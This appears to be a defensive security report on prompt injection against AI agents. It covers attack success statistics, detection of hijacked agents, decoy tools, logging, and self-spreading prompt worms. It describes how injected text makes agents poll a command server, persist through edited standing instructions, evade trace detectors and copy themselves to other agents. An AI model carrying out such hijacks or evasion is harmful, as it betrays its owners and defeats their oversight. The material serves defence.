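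Those comparisons concern older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, each have a section on prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives robustness figures of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna, taken from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card. If these figures are right, about 3% to 4% of attacks succeeded, but we can't fairly compare this with Anthropic's 1.0% without knowing the number of attempts and the kind of attack.

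Anthropic's own figures also go out of date quickly. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in its system card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. By November the company had released Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that model's system card. An owner choosing a model should check the newest card rather than rely on a ranking from the summer.

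### What repeated attempts change

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. An attacker who keeps sending emails can therefore be likely to succeed even if each email rarely works.

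Real results rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula with four tests, including VentureBeat's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% by 200 attempts | Over 99.9% |
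| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% by 10 attempts | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, the same attacks | 4.7% | 63% by 100 attempts | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% by 15 attempts | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% by 25 attempts | Over 99.9% |

If attempts on Opus 4.6 had been independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, and success would have been almost certain long before the 200th. The attempts must therefore be correlated, so an attacker who has failed several times in a scenario is more likely than average to fail again.

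The simplest explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in four of ten scenarios and never in the other six. The average success rate for one attempt is 20%, so the formula predicts 89% after ten attempts. The true figure is 40%, because the attacker soon breaks the four weak scenarios but never the rest. Something similar probably happened with Opus 4.6. Eleven successes in 14 scenarios would give a rate of 78.6%, and Anthropic's more recent computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, so the attacker may have failed every time in three of them.

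The average is therefore a poor guide for any one operator. If a company's agent does something similar to a weak scenario, the company should expect a persistent attacker to succeed, even if the published average is low. It needs to know which scenarios failed so that it can remove the permission involved or require approval. For example, if invitations are the weak point, the assistant could handle them in a session that can't search the mailbox.

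The scenarios that resisted attack aren't necessarily safe either. The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from each failure, and a better attacker can break scenarios that a weaker one couldn't. The older version of Shade broke 27 of the 40 coding scenarios on Opus 5, and the stronger version broke all of them.

If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 people, and each person's assistant has a 0.1% chance of being hijacked, ten assistants will be hijacked on average, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. But if the assistants all run the same model and harness, the successes may cluster, so that one email fails almost everywhere and another works on hundreds. A company that runs many identical agents should plan for many of them being hijacked at once.

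An operator can also use the formula in reverse to set a target. To keep the chance of any success in 100 independent attempts below 1%, each attempt must have no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes. Few operators could run such a test for every task, so limiting the attempts and the damage is usually more practical. For example, the harness could stop the assistant from reading mail from a sender after the first detected attack, although an attacker can change addresses.

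### What a buyer or auditor should ask for

A statement such as "blocks 99% of prompt injections" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. The supplier should be able to provide:

- the exact configuration it tested, including the model version, any substitute models, the harness, the tools, their permissions and the safeguards
- results for each harmful outcome and each place where testers planted attacks
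- who wrote the attacks, what they knew about the defences, and whether they could revise their attempts
- the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios broken, at one attempt and at larger numbers
- the share of ordinary tasks completed, with the number of false alarms and approval requests
- records of the successful attacks, and what the supplier changed afterwards

The share of attempts that succeed can be much lower than the share of scenarios that attackers break. In the browser test of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, but attackers broke 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63%. An auditor should rerun some of the tests and add a few new attacks, since a supplier may have defended only against the attacks in its report.

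Owners can learn more by asking for results with each safeguard turned off in turn. If the assistant resists every attack only while the scanner is running, some attacks could succeed if the scanner failed or someone switched it off. The results also show whether each safeguard reduces the number of successful attacks. In Fable 5.1's computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded with the scanner, the same number as without it.

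### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, harness, tools and permissions tested. Changing the harness alone can invalidate the result. In Pirch and colleagues' experiments, the same model resisted far more attacks in IronClaw than in OpenClaw. A new version of a harness might also start adding memories to the system prompt, where a hostile line would have more influence on the model.

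New tools give attackers more places to plant an attack and more ways to cause harm. Suppose the assistant passed its test when it could search the mailbox but couldn't share documents. If the owner later adds a document-sharing tool, an attacker could make the assistant share the contract with an outside account, which nobody tested because the assistant couldn't do it then. The number of tool combinations also grows quickly. Five tools make ten pairs and ten tools make 45, and a harmful action may need only one particular pair.

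The owner can rerun the first test automatically after every update, using the same planted emails and checking programs. This will catch old weaknesses that return, but not new ones, so people who know what has changed should also try new attacks whenever the agent gets a new tool, wider permissions or a different model. Until they finish, the owner can leave any new tool out of sessions in which the agent reads strangers' mail. If the provider updates the model unannounced, the owner may not know to test again, so the contract should require notice or let the owner stay on a fixed version.

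## Detecting agents that have been taken over

An attack that nobody tried may eventually work, however well the owner tests the assistant. The owner then needs to notice that someone else is directing it. Network defenders have the same problem with captured machines, whose owners usually see nothing wrong. In 2007 and 2008, overlapping teams of researchers built three systems that recognise such machines from their network traffic. Many of the signals these systems used have counterparts in agents.

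### How BotHunter follows an infection

As Gu, Porras and colleagues explained in *BotHunter* (2007), most infections of the time involved some of the same five events, which a monitor at the edge of the network could observe:

1. An outside machine scans the network for weaknesses.
2. It attacks one of the internal machines.
3. The internal machine downloads the full malicious program.
4. It contacts a command-and-control server.
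5. It starts scanning other machines on the internet.

None of these events is strong evidence on its own, because strangers scan networks constantly and employees often download programs. BotHunter reports a machine if it detects an attack on that machine followed by at least one of the last three events. It also reports a machine that shows two of the last three events without a visible attack, since the malware may have arrived on a laptop or in an email. The events can come in almost any order, but they must occur within a set period.

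BotHunter detected 1,920 of the 2,019 infections (95.1%) that succeeded on decoy Windows machines over three weeks. Corrupted recordings caused most of the misses. However, the infections were not very varied, because they all came in through the same two network services.

On a busy campus network, BotHunter's sensors produced more than 2.5 million warnings in four months, which BotHunter combined and reduced to 98 reports. Gu and colleagues couldn't check every report, so they assumed all 98 were false. On a quieter laboratory network with about 130 active addresses, BotHunter raised one false alarm in ten days, triggered by a large file transfer.

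### How BotSniffer and BotMiner find groups

BotHunter examines each machine separately, while BotSniffer, which Gu and colleagues published in 2008, compares machines that connect to the same server. When an attacker sends an order, the captured machines tend to carry it out at about the same time and send back similar replies. People in a chat room rarely do this repeatedly.

BotSniffer keeps a running score for each group of machines. Suppose two machines respond alike 80% of the time if they belong to a botnet and 15% of the time if they don't. Each matching response then raises the score by ln(0.80/0.15) ≈ 1.67, and each mismatch lowers it by ln(0.85/0.20) ≈ 1.45. Gu and colleagues accepted a 0.5% risk of a false alarm and a 1% risk of a miss, which puts the alarm threshold at ln(0.99/0.005) ≈ 5.29, so four matches in a row are enough to trigger an alarm.

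BotSniffer detected the botnet in all eight recordings that contained one. In about 189 days of ordinary chat traffic, it wrongly identified 11 of 6,848 servers as botnet controllers. All 11 errors came from a fallback method used when the monitor can see only one member of a group. In one of them, several people in a chat channel had typed long rows of @ signs at about the same time.

BotSniffer was designed for botnets with a central server. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) removed this restriction. It groups machines by communication patterns, such as the number of connections per hour and the amount of data in each, and separately by suspicious activities, such as scanning, sending spam or downloading the same program. Machines that are grouped together both times probably belong to a botnet, even if they contact different servers.

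BotMiner found all eight botnets in its test. It identified three of the four machines in one botnet and at least 99.6% of the machines in each of the others. On ten days of campus traffic, it wrongly flagged between 0% and 1% of the normal machines each day, or at most nine machines. The test somewhat favoured BotMiner because the recording of the largest botnet contained only the control traffic, and Gu and colleagues assumed that BotMiner would also have detected the scanning.

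These results are nearly two decades old and don't measure how well the methods work against current botnets, but they show that combining weak signals can reduce millions of warnings to a number people can investigate.

### The same signals in agents

The table translates the main signals for someone who operates agents. Each one also has harmless causes.

| Signal | In a botnet | In a hijacked agent | Harmless causes |
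|---|---|---|---|
| Regular check-ins | A machine asks a server for orders every few minutes | The agent fetches the same page whenever its timer fires | Healthy agents check mail and calendars on timers |
| Rare destinations | A server that few other machines contact | A site or account that the task doesn't need | Research on a new supplier |
| Many acting alike | Machines scan or send spam together | Agents make the same unusual tool call within an hour | A shared update, or the start of the working day |
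| Unusual sequences | An attack, a download and contact with a server | Listing tools, searching for passwords, then sending a file | The owner's first request of a new kind |
| Failures | Failed connections caused by scanning | Refused recipients, forbidden files and missing tools | An expired token or a broken tool |
| Changed files | Malware adds itself to the programs that start with the machine | New lines in the standing instructions, the schedule or a skill | A change by the owner or an update |

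BotHunter couldn't use the last signal because its monitor covered only traffic entering and leaving the network. An agent's operator is better placed because the harness handles every tool call and can compare the configuration files with approved copies.

The operator can also adapt BotHunter's rule for combining evidence. For the office assistant, a schedule change that the owner didn't make could raise an alarm by itself. A new destination might raise an alarm only if the assistant had also searched for passwords or attempted a forbidden call in the same session.

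### Agent Commander

These signals would have to detect attacks like those Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who got past Claude Code's auto mode, demonstrated in March 2026. *Agent Commander*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a server that gives orders to hijacked agents. Rehberger used indirect prompt injection to hijack OpenClaw through an email it received, NanoClaw through a web page it visited, and Kimi Claw through a document it analysed.

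The injected text made each agent repeatedly contact Rehberger's server for new instructions. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a list of instructions in a file, and the attack added an instruction to contact the server. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the attack created a scheduled task instead. The attack didn't need to install malware because each agent's own software kept up the contact.

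The orders were in plain language. For example, Rehberger asked an agent to open the Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it, and the agent worked out the steps. OpenClaw lets a heartbeat finish without sending the user a message, which helped hide the activity.

BotHunter would probably have missed these agents. Its rules for recognising an attack detect malicious code in network traffic and don't cover persuasive emails. If BotHunter hasn't detected the original attack, it needs two outward events. These agents produced only one, contact with a server, because they downloaded no malicious program and didn't scan other machines unless someone ordered them to.

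Regular timing would have been little help in detecting a hijacked OpenClaw agent, which might check in 48 times a day, because a healthy one wakes just as often. The destination is a better clue, because most owners' agents have no reason to contact Rehberger's server. The clearest evidence is the new instruction in the heartbeat file or the new scheduled task. Embrace The Red recommends checking configuration files and skills for changes, and keeping an inventory of which agents run where.

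Comparing a file with an approved copy works well for standing instructions, which should rarely change, but less well for notes, which the assistant is supposed to edit. The owner can let the assistant edit its notes but not the schedule or standing instructions. The check also has to cover tasks stored in a database.

Some of the hijacked agents followed their orders only in part, and one eventually ignored them. Another noticed the added instruction while summarising its daily notes, some time after the attack. The post doesn't give the frequency of these outcomes, so an owner shouldn't rely on an agent to report its own hijacking. Partial obedience also makes detection harder. Malware on 100 machines carries out an order in much the same way on each machine, but 100 agents might interpret the same sentence differently and finish at different times.

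Rehberger expects future hijacked agents to check in much less often, perhaps by leaving information somewhere for the attacker to collect. Switching from the half-hourly heartbeats to weekly contact would cut the number of check-ins from 336 a week to one.

### Eight agents and one rare site

A company with many agents can look for several of them contacting the same unusual site. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.001 chance of visiting a given rare site on any day. On average, one agent visits the site each day. If the agents act independently, the chance that eight or more visit on the same day is

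P(X ≥ 8) = 1 − Σ C(1000, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00001,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 7. Eight visitors would therefore turn up by chance about once in 100,000 days, so an alarm at eight looks very reliable.

That figure is for one site chosen beforehand. If the company watches 10,000 such sites, chance alone will produce an alarm about every ten days. Raising the alarm threshold from eight agents to twelve would bring the combined rate back to about once in 100,000 days.

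The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Suppose a harness update makes every agent read a new documentation page. All 1,000 agents may contact the site hosting it that morning, although the calculation gives a probability of nearly zero for even eight doing so.

A much weaker connection between the agents can still make false alarms far more common. Suppose that on one day in 100, a shared cause, such as a news story or a popular new skill, raises each agent's chance of visiting the site from 0.001 to 0.01. On those days the expected number of visitors is ten, and the chance of at least eight is about 78%. The company would get a false alarm about every 130 days, nearly 800 times as often as in the first calculation.

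Many of BotMiner's false alarms came from normal machines downloading programs from websites that weren't on its list of trusted sites.

A company can compare agents that have the same version, skills and type of work, and check alarms against its record of updates. If only the agents with one new skill contacted the site that set off the alarm, that skill is the likely cause. An attacker who takes over a popular skill would produce the same pattern, so even when an update explains the alarm, someone has to check whether the new version is supposed to contact the site.

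### Healthy agents are automated too

BotSniffer could assume that normal users behave independently because those users were people. But a company's healthy agents start tasks on timers, run the same software and often receive the same instructions, so their behaviour resembles a botnet's.

Suppose two healthy agents respond alike 60% of the time, rather than the 15% assumed in BotSniffer's original settings. Under those settings, the healthy agents' score would rise by an average of about 0.42 per comparison (0.6 × 1.67 − 0.4 × 1.45), so the detector would usually end up reporting them as a botnet. Changing the setting to 60% fixes this, but each match then adds only ln(0.80/0.60) ≈ 0.29 to the score. The detector would need 19 matches in a row to raise an alarm, compared with four for people.

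An operator can check whether each agent's actions fit its task. Forwarding a contract is normal if the owner asked for it, but suspicious if the owner only asked for a summary of the morning's mail. Several research groups have therefore built detectors that examine an agent's trace, the record of its tool calls and their results.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors on finished sessions. One detector did well by the usual measure. Given a hijacked session and a harmless one, it scored the hijacked session higher about 88% of the time. But hijacked sessions are rare in practice, so most of its alarms would be false, as happens with scanners. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 203 alarms, of which only 15 would be real.

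The detectors also raised more false alarms when tools were unfamiliar. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools one detector knew, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19% to 66%. For a second detector, which read the order of the tool calls, the share rose from 4.5% to 74%. Training the detectors with some of the names missing largely fixed the problem in the second detector. An owner who often installs new skills should therefore expect a trained detector's false-alarm rate to change.

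None of the detectors trained on one benchmark did better than guessing on another, AgentDojo. An attacker may also be able to influence what a detector measures. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected text cut the share of attacks the first detector caught from 77% to 3%, because it had learned to associate short tool results with attacks. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer injections would still have hijacked an agent.

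A general-purpose language model did better on unfamiliar data. It used AlignmentCheck, a set of instructions published by Meta for judging whether each action serves the user's request. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 88% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 3.8% of the harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, about one alarm in three would be real. On the other benchmark, only about one in 19 would be.

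Other published results vary just as widely. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a trace detector that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. Operators should therefore measure a detector's false alarms on their own agents before connecting it to anything that interrupts them.

### Decoys inside the agent

A decoy is a fake tool, credential or file that no legitimate task touches. If an agent uses one, something has probably gone wrong. Network defenders have long planted fake servers and passwords for the same reason. Decoy use is a warning sign regardless of how similar healthy agents are to each other.

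Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, put decoys among an agent's own tools. Their system, published in May, checks each tool call in three ways before it runs:

- Fake tools have names that suggest stealing data or taking control of the system. Calling one returns an error and raises an alarm.
- Five fake credentials, including an administrator's password and a database login, raise an alarm if they appear in an outgoing call.
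- An allow-list covers values such as bank accounts, email domains and web addresses. Any other value raises an alarm.

The checks add less than 50 milliseconds to a tool call, and they don't need another language model or depend on the language of the attack. By comparison, Protect AI's scanner flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish text in the same study.

Rassul and Rashid tested the system on AgentDojo with four models and attacks in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mix of English and Kurdish. They report that it caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5 mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs.

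The detection rates are hard to interpret because the paper's counts conflict. For GPT-4o mini, it reports 129 successful attacks in 512 runs, or about 25%, but also a success rate of 10.0%. For GPT-5 mini, it reports both 125 successful attacks and a success rate of zero. The counts of 129 and 125 may include runs in which the agent only attempted a forbidden action. If touching a trap counted as a successful attack, the detection rate would be high by definition.

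The false-alarm result also needs some caution. Rassul and Rashid tested only GPT-4o mini, running 97 tasks five times each. They calculate that the true rate could be as high as 0.79%, but their calculation treats all 485 runs as independent. If only the 97 tasks are treated as independent, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 4%.

AgentShield's allow-list raised the most alarms on all four models, including 120 on GPT-4o mini, compared with 15 for the fake tools. An operator who already blocks unlisted recipients would therefore gain less from AgentShield than its overall detection rate suggests, although the fake tools could still reveal a hijacked agent looking for ways to do harm. The fake credentials caught attacks aimed at stealing credentials, but they caught nothing in the standard tests because the agents never browsed the files that contained them.

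In another test, the attackers knew about the defence. All 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o mini set off an alarm, and no attacks succeeded on GPT-5 mini. On two open-weight models, seven of 41 successful attacks escaped detection. Some of the seven contained bank account numbers with extra spaces, which the exact comparison missed, and others put stolen credentials in a field that the system didn't check. The researchers wrote these attacks by hand, so an attacker who kept revising them might find more gaps.

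AgentShield can't detect an attack that uses real tools with permitted values. For example, if a criminal controls the mailbox of one of the assistant's approved contacts, the assistant can email that contact without touching a decoy.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whether language models recognise decoys, though it tested agents that were attacking websites rather than hijacked assistants. One attack system, ARTEX, reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, despite instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In five of those 30 tasks, its report correctly identified something else as a decoy. The paper also cites research showing that suitable prompts can make agents good at spotting such traps, so decoys may become less effective as attackers adapt.

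The office assistant's owner could put a fake login for an unused service in an archived email. The assistant might come across that email during an ordinary search, so the alarm should go off when someone tries the login or the assistant sends it out, not when the assistant reads it.

### Orders through trusted AI services

Botnet detection works best when the control channel looks different from normal traffic. BotHunter, for example, had 246 rules for recognising contact with known kinds of control server. But an order to a hijacked agent can be an ordinary sentence, such as a request for the latest version of a contract, and no such rule would identify it.

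The traffic's destination may also look ordinary. BotMiner ignored traffic to the most popular websites to reduce its workload, and Gu and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could hide their control channel on one of those sites. Attackers have since done something similar with AI services.

In July 2025, Microsoft found the SesameOp malware while investigating an espionage case in which the attackers had been inside a network for several months. The malware used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, to exchange messages with the attackers. It fetched encrypted commands from an OpenAI account, ran them on the infected machine and posted the encrypted results back, without using any of OpenAI's models. To the network owner, the traffic looked like that of a program using a well-known AI service.

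SesameOp needed an account, which OpenAI could disable. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) demonstrated a command channel that needed no account. Its test malware opened the public web version of Grok or Microsoft Copilot in a hidden window and asked it to summarise a page on a site the researchers controlled. The request carried data to the site, and the summary returned a command to the malware. Both assistants were open to anonymous visitors at the time, so the providers could not block the channel by closing an account or cancelling a key.

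In both cases, malware already running on the machine used an AI service to pass messages, so a network owner can't assume traffic is safe just because it goes to a trusted AI company. Check Point Research advises defenders to watch connections to AI services for automated or unusual use. Neither case involved a hijacked agent, so they don't show how often attackers control agents this way.

Unexpected contact with a model service can reveal malware, but a hijacked agent doesn't leave this clue. Microsoft published a search that lists which programs on a company's machines contact OpenAI's service, and on how many days. A programming utility or an unknown process on that list would deserve investigation. But the office assistant's harness is supposed to contact its model service all day, so a hijacked assistant would look normal in this search.

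### What each party can see

The agent's operator, the owner of its network and its model provider each see a different part of an attack. The table applies to an agent that uses a commercial model over an encrypted connection.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see | Most useful signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The owner's request, tool calls, refusals, files and schedule | Attacks on other companies' agents | A changed schedule, a used decoy, or an action that doesn't fit the request |
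| Network owner | Destinations, times and amounts of data, and sometimes the program responsible | The text of requests and replies | A rare destination, or an unexpected program contacting an AI service |
| Model provider | Prompts, replies and account activity across many customers | What happened after a tool call, and whom the owner trusts | The same hostile text reaching many customers, or sudden unusual use of a key |

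Suppose a hidden passage in the supplier's email makes the assistant send the contract to an outside address. The network owner sees a normal connection to the mail server. The provider receives the passage and the model's request to send a message, but may not know whether the address belongs to a colleague. The operator has the best chance of recognising this attack because it can see that the assistant's owner asked only for a summary.

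The model provider is better placed than any single operator to detect an attack that sends the same email to thousands of people. Each operator sees only one odd request, but the provider could notice the same passage in many customers' prompts if it keeps them and its contracts allow it to examine them. An owner who runs the model on a private server keeps the text private but loses this help.

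In the SesameOp case, Microsoft examined the infected machines and gave its findings to OpenAI. OpenAI identified the account involved and confirmed that the account had made only limited use of its service. Neither company could have seen both the infection and the account's activity from its own records.

### Logging prompts and tool calls

Embrace The Red argues that companies need to monitor prompts, because it is otherwise extremely hard to work out why an agent took an action. For example, if an assistant reads 50 emails in a morning and one of them causes it to send out a contract, a list of tool calls would show that it sent the contract but not which email caused it to. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a method that starts from a suspicious tool call and works back through the earlier ones to find the injected text, which is possible only if the operator has kept a record of the prompts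 and tool calls.

The agent also must not have access to the record, since a hijacked agent might delete or change it. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes sending each event to an isolated logging system, where fixed rules select risky actions and a language model examines only those before they go ahead. Having a model read everything would be slow and expensive for a company with many agents.

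A full log is a serious privacy risk. The office assistant's log would contain contracts, login codes, colleagues' medical appointments and messages from people who never agreed to be monitored. It would also bring together material from the mailbox, the calendar and the web, so someone who broke into the log could steal all of it without hijacking the assistant.

The operator can reduce the risk by recording less text. Tool names, times, recipients, file names and the source of each piece of context are enough to reveal many unusual actions. The harness can also store a hash of each email instead of its contents, which still lets the operator check whether two agents read exactly the same message. The check fails if the attacker changes a single character in each copy.

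A monitor may be able to detect a hijacked agent without reading the agent's mail. In Abbasi and colleagues' test, AlignmentCheck saw the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tools' results, so it never read the injected text. It still did far better on AgentDojo than the detectors trained on another benchmark. The agent's actions can still contain private material, such as the body of an outgoing message.

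Deleting logs early protects privacy but can remove evidence an investigator needs. The SesameOp attackers had been in the network for months before anyone found them. A company that kept full prompts for only 30 days would have none left from the start of an attack that long. It could keep the full text for a month, with access limited to investigators, and keep a shorter record of tool calls and configuration changes for a year. An investigator could still find out when the assistant's schedule changed, and perhaps which email it had just read, even if the logged copy of the email was gone.

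## Stopping spread from one agent to others

An attacker who hijacks one assistant may be able to use it to hijack others, because the assistant writes to people who know its owner, and some of those people have assistants that read their mail. On ordinary networks, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help is called a worm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that the Morris worm of 1988 spread across the early internet within hours, and that a later worm, Slammer, infected most vulnerable machines in about ten minutes.

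### How a prompt copies itself

A hostile prompt can spread in a similar way if it includes an instruction to copy the prompt into whatever the agent writes next. Suppose the hidden passage in the supplier's email contains such an instruction. When the office assistant drafts a note to Dana, it adds the passage at the end. Dana's assistant reads the note, follows the passage and adds it to Dana's next message. Dana's assistant may trust the passage more than the office assistant did, because the note came from a colleague.

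Agents that share a memory can pass on a malicious prompt without messaging each other. If one agent saves the prompt in shared notes, every agent that reads those notes receives it. In a group chat, one message can reach all the agents in the group.

To spread the attack, each agent has to read the malicious text, obey it, and reproduce it well enough for it to work on the next agent. The spread stops if any of these steps fails.

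### Morris II

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, an early example of a worm that spreads between AI agents. It targets email assistants that keep old messages in a searchable database. When the user asks for a draft, the assistant retrieves the messages most similar to the new one and adds them to the model's context. If one of them is a hostile email containing the worm's prompt, the model copies the prompt into the draft, along with private details from the other messages. Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the prompt can be retrieved and copied again.

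Cohen and colleagues tested this on an assistant they built to run on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the emails of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails are public. When the assistant retrieved 20 old emails for each draft, the whole attack, including passing the prompt on, worked in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts.

The attack depended heavily on whether the assistant retrieved the hostile email. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the database, it found the email 77% of the time if the email opened with a paragraph about Enron, but only about 20% of the time if it opened with a friendly greeting. An attacker can therefore target a company by opening the email with a paragraph about it.

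The researchers also passed the prompt along chains of 20 employees. They put the hostile email in the context at every step, so this tested copying but not retrieval. The success rate stayed above 90% until the 11th step and then fell, reaching 40% to 80% by the 20th, depending on how many other emails were in the context.

The stolen details went to whoever the user was writing to, because the attacker couldn't use the prompt to choose the recipient. That could embarrass the user but wouldn't earn a criminal much. An assistant that can choose recipients would be more dangerous.

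Cohen and colleagues also proposed a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which compares each draft with the emails in the model's context. An ordinary reply mostly uses new wording, but a self-copying prompt has to appear in both the draft and those emails. The detector measures the overlap in three ways, and a small classifier determines whether to warn the user. It caught every attack in the main test and flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts. At that rate, an assistant that drafts 30 emails a day would trigger a false alarm roughly every other day.

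The detector did less well on a different collection of emails, and the researchers didn't test it against attackers who adapt. It also depends on the prompt staying much the same. An attacker could evade detection by having the assistant pass on a link to the instructions, which would leave little text to compare.

### Worms on real agent software

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) later used this kind of link in *AgentWorm* to spread a prompt between unmodified copies of OpenClaw on their own machines. The prompt gets an agent to change its standing instructions, adding a task to run whenever it starts and a rule to pass the prompt on in group chats. OpenClaw loads these instructions at the start of each session, so the infection survives a restart. In all 90 tests of persistence, the text was still there after five restarts.

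The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, allowing up to three attempts in each. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the prompt, carried out the attacker's task after a restart and passed the prompt on. The overall success rate was 63%, and rates for individual models ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. They didn't test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

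| What the infected agent passes on | Trials that succeeded | Average length of chain (limit of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| A recommendation for a hostile skill | 82% | 4.8 |
| The text of the prompt | 55% | 3.0 |

Chains that relied on text were shorter because each model reworded the prompt a little, until an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from another agent. Links and skills avoid this rewording because every new victim receives the original.

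*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) showed that a prompt can also spread between different kinds of agent. A prompt spread over three steps both within each of three open-source frameworks and between frameworks. It got into files that the agents reread on a timer, so nobody had to do anything after the first message. But the two models reported on, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old and followed the prompt every time.

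A malicious prompt can spread between assistants that have no contact with each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated offices in which each person has a private assistant and people exchange ordinary documents. One assistant reads a report containing the malicious prompt and saves its instructions in memory. When its user later asks for a new document, the assistant sends the draft to the attacker's server, which inserts a copy of the prompt. A colleague's assistant then reads the document. In the larger simulations, the prompt reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight steps.

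Models may reword a malicious prompt when they copy it. Fetching a fresh copy avoids this problem, but requires each assistant to contact an unknown server. Strict egress filtering blocks that connection, so the prompt can then spread only through the models' own copying, which gets worse at every step. The allow-list for the office assistant would also block the upload.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a smaller risk from ideas that agents pass on by persuading each other, such as a devotion to whales or a belief that AI should rule over people. In a team of six coding agents, harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief in AI rule spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the infected agent could message only one other agent, the idea usually got no further.

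### Defences that stop the copying

Papadopoulos and colleagues report that a short warning in an agent's system prompt made the agent almost immune. Zhang and colleagues found warnings much less effective. Their most specific warning, which told agents never to change their own files at the request of a message, web page or skill, cut the attack success rate only from 65% to 37%.

The attacks differ enough to explain this. A model that has been warned can easily recognise a message about the liberation of AI, but the OpenClaw prompt looks like a routine set-up step. The OpenClaw warning was also in the file that the attack changed, and when the model read both the warning and the hostile steps, it tended to follow whichever was more specific. A warning is easy to add but not reliable enough to depend on.

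When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands OpenClaw could use, the attacker's task never ran, so no trial counted as a success. That result was misleading, because agents still saved the attacker's prompt in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. These agents do no visible harm themselves, but they can infect an agent with wider permissions.

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the infection completely, because it discarded any changes to the standing instructions when the session ended. None of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read turned it on, although 51 required callers to log in. Requiring a login doesn't help, since the prompt arrives through a chat the agent is already allowed to read. Even with the sandbox on, a prompt like Morris II would stay in the mailbox, where the assistant could retrieve it again.

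Zha and Wang tested what happens when an agent loses individual permissions. Without permission to send messages, the agent stayed infected but couldn't infect others. Without permission to write files, it could still pass on the malicious prompt but didn't retain it afterwards. Only removing both permissions stopped the persistence and the spread, but the agent could then no longer do its normal work.

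Zha and Wang propose controlling the order in which agents read untrusted text and take risky actions. If untrusted text may have influenced a file, the harness won't load that file into the context of an agent that can take risky actions. An agent that has just read an outside message can't take those actions either, including sending messages to other agents. They prove that under these rules a prompt can't complete the cycle it needs to spread, provided that the harness checks every read and never misses an untrusted source.

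This defence, like the stricter rule David C quotes, would stop an assistant that has read a supplier's question from answering it without help. Zha and Wang say ordinary work continued in their tests, but they give no figures for this and tried the defence on only one framework.

### The reproduction number

An imperfect defence can still stop an outbreak if it keeps the reproduction number, R, below 1. R, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of further agents or machines that each compromised one infects. If R is 2, one infected agent leads to two more, then four, then eight, with more than 1,000 new infections in the tenth round. If R is 0.5, each round is on average half the size of the last, and the whole outbreak averages 1/(1 − R) = 2 agents, including the first.

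Morris II's rate of one copy in five emails allows a rough example. Suppose an infected assistant drafts 20 emails a day, each to a different person, and one recipient in ten has a vulnerable assistant. If the owner cleans up after one day, then

R = 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.4,

and the prompt soon dies out. If the owner takes five working days, R is 2 and the prompt spreads. Finding infections quickly can therefore matter as much as blocking them.

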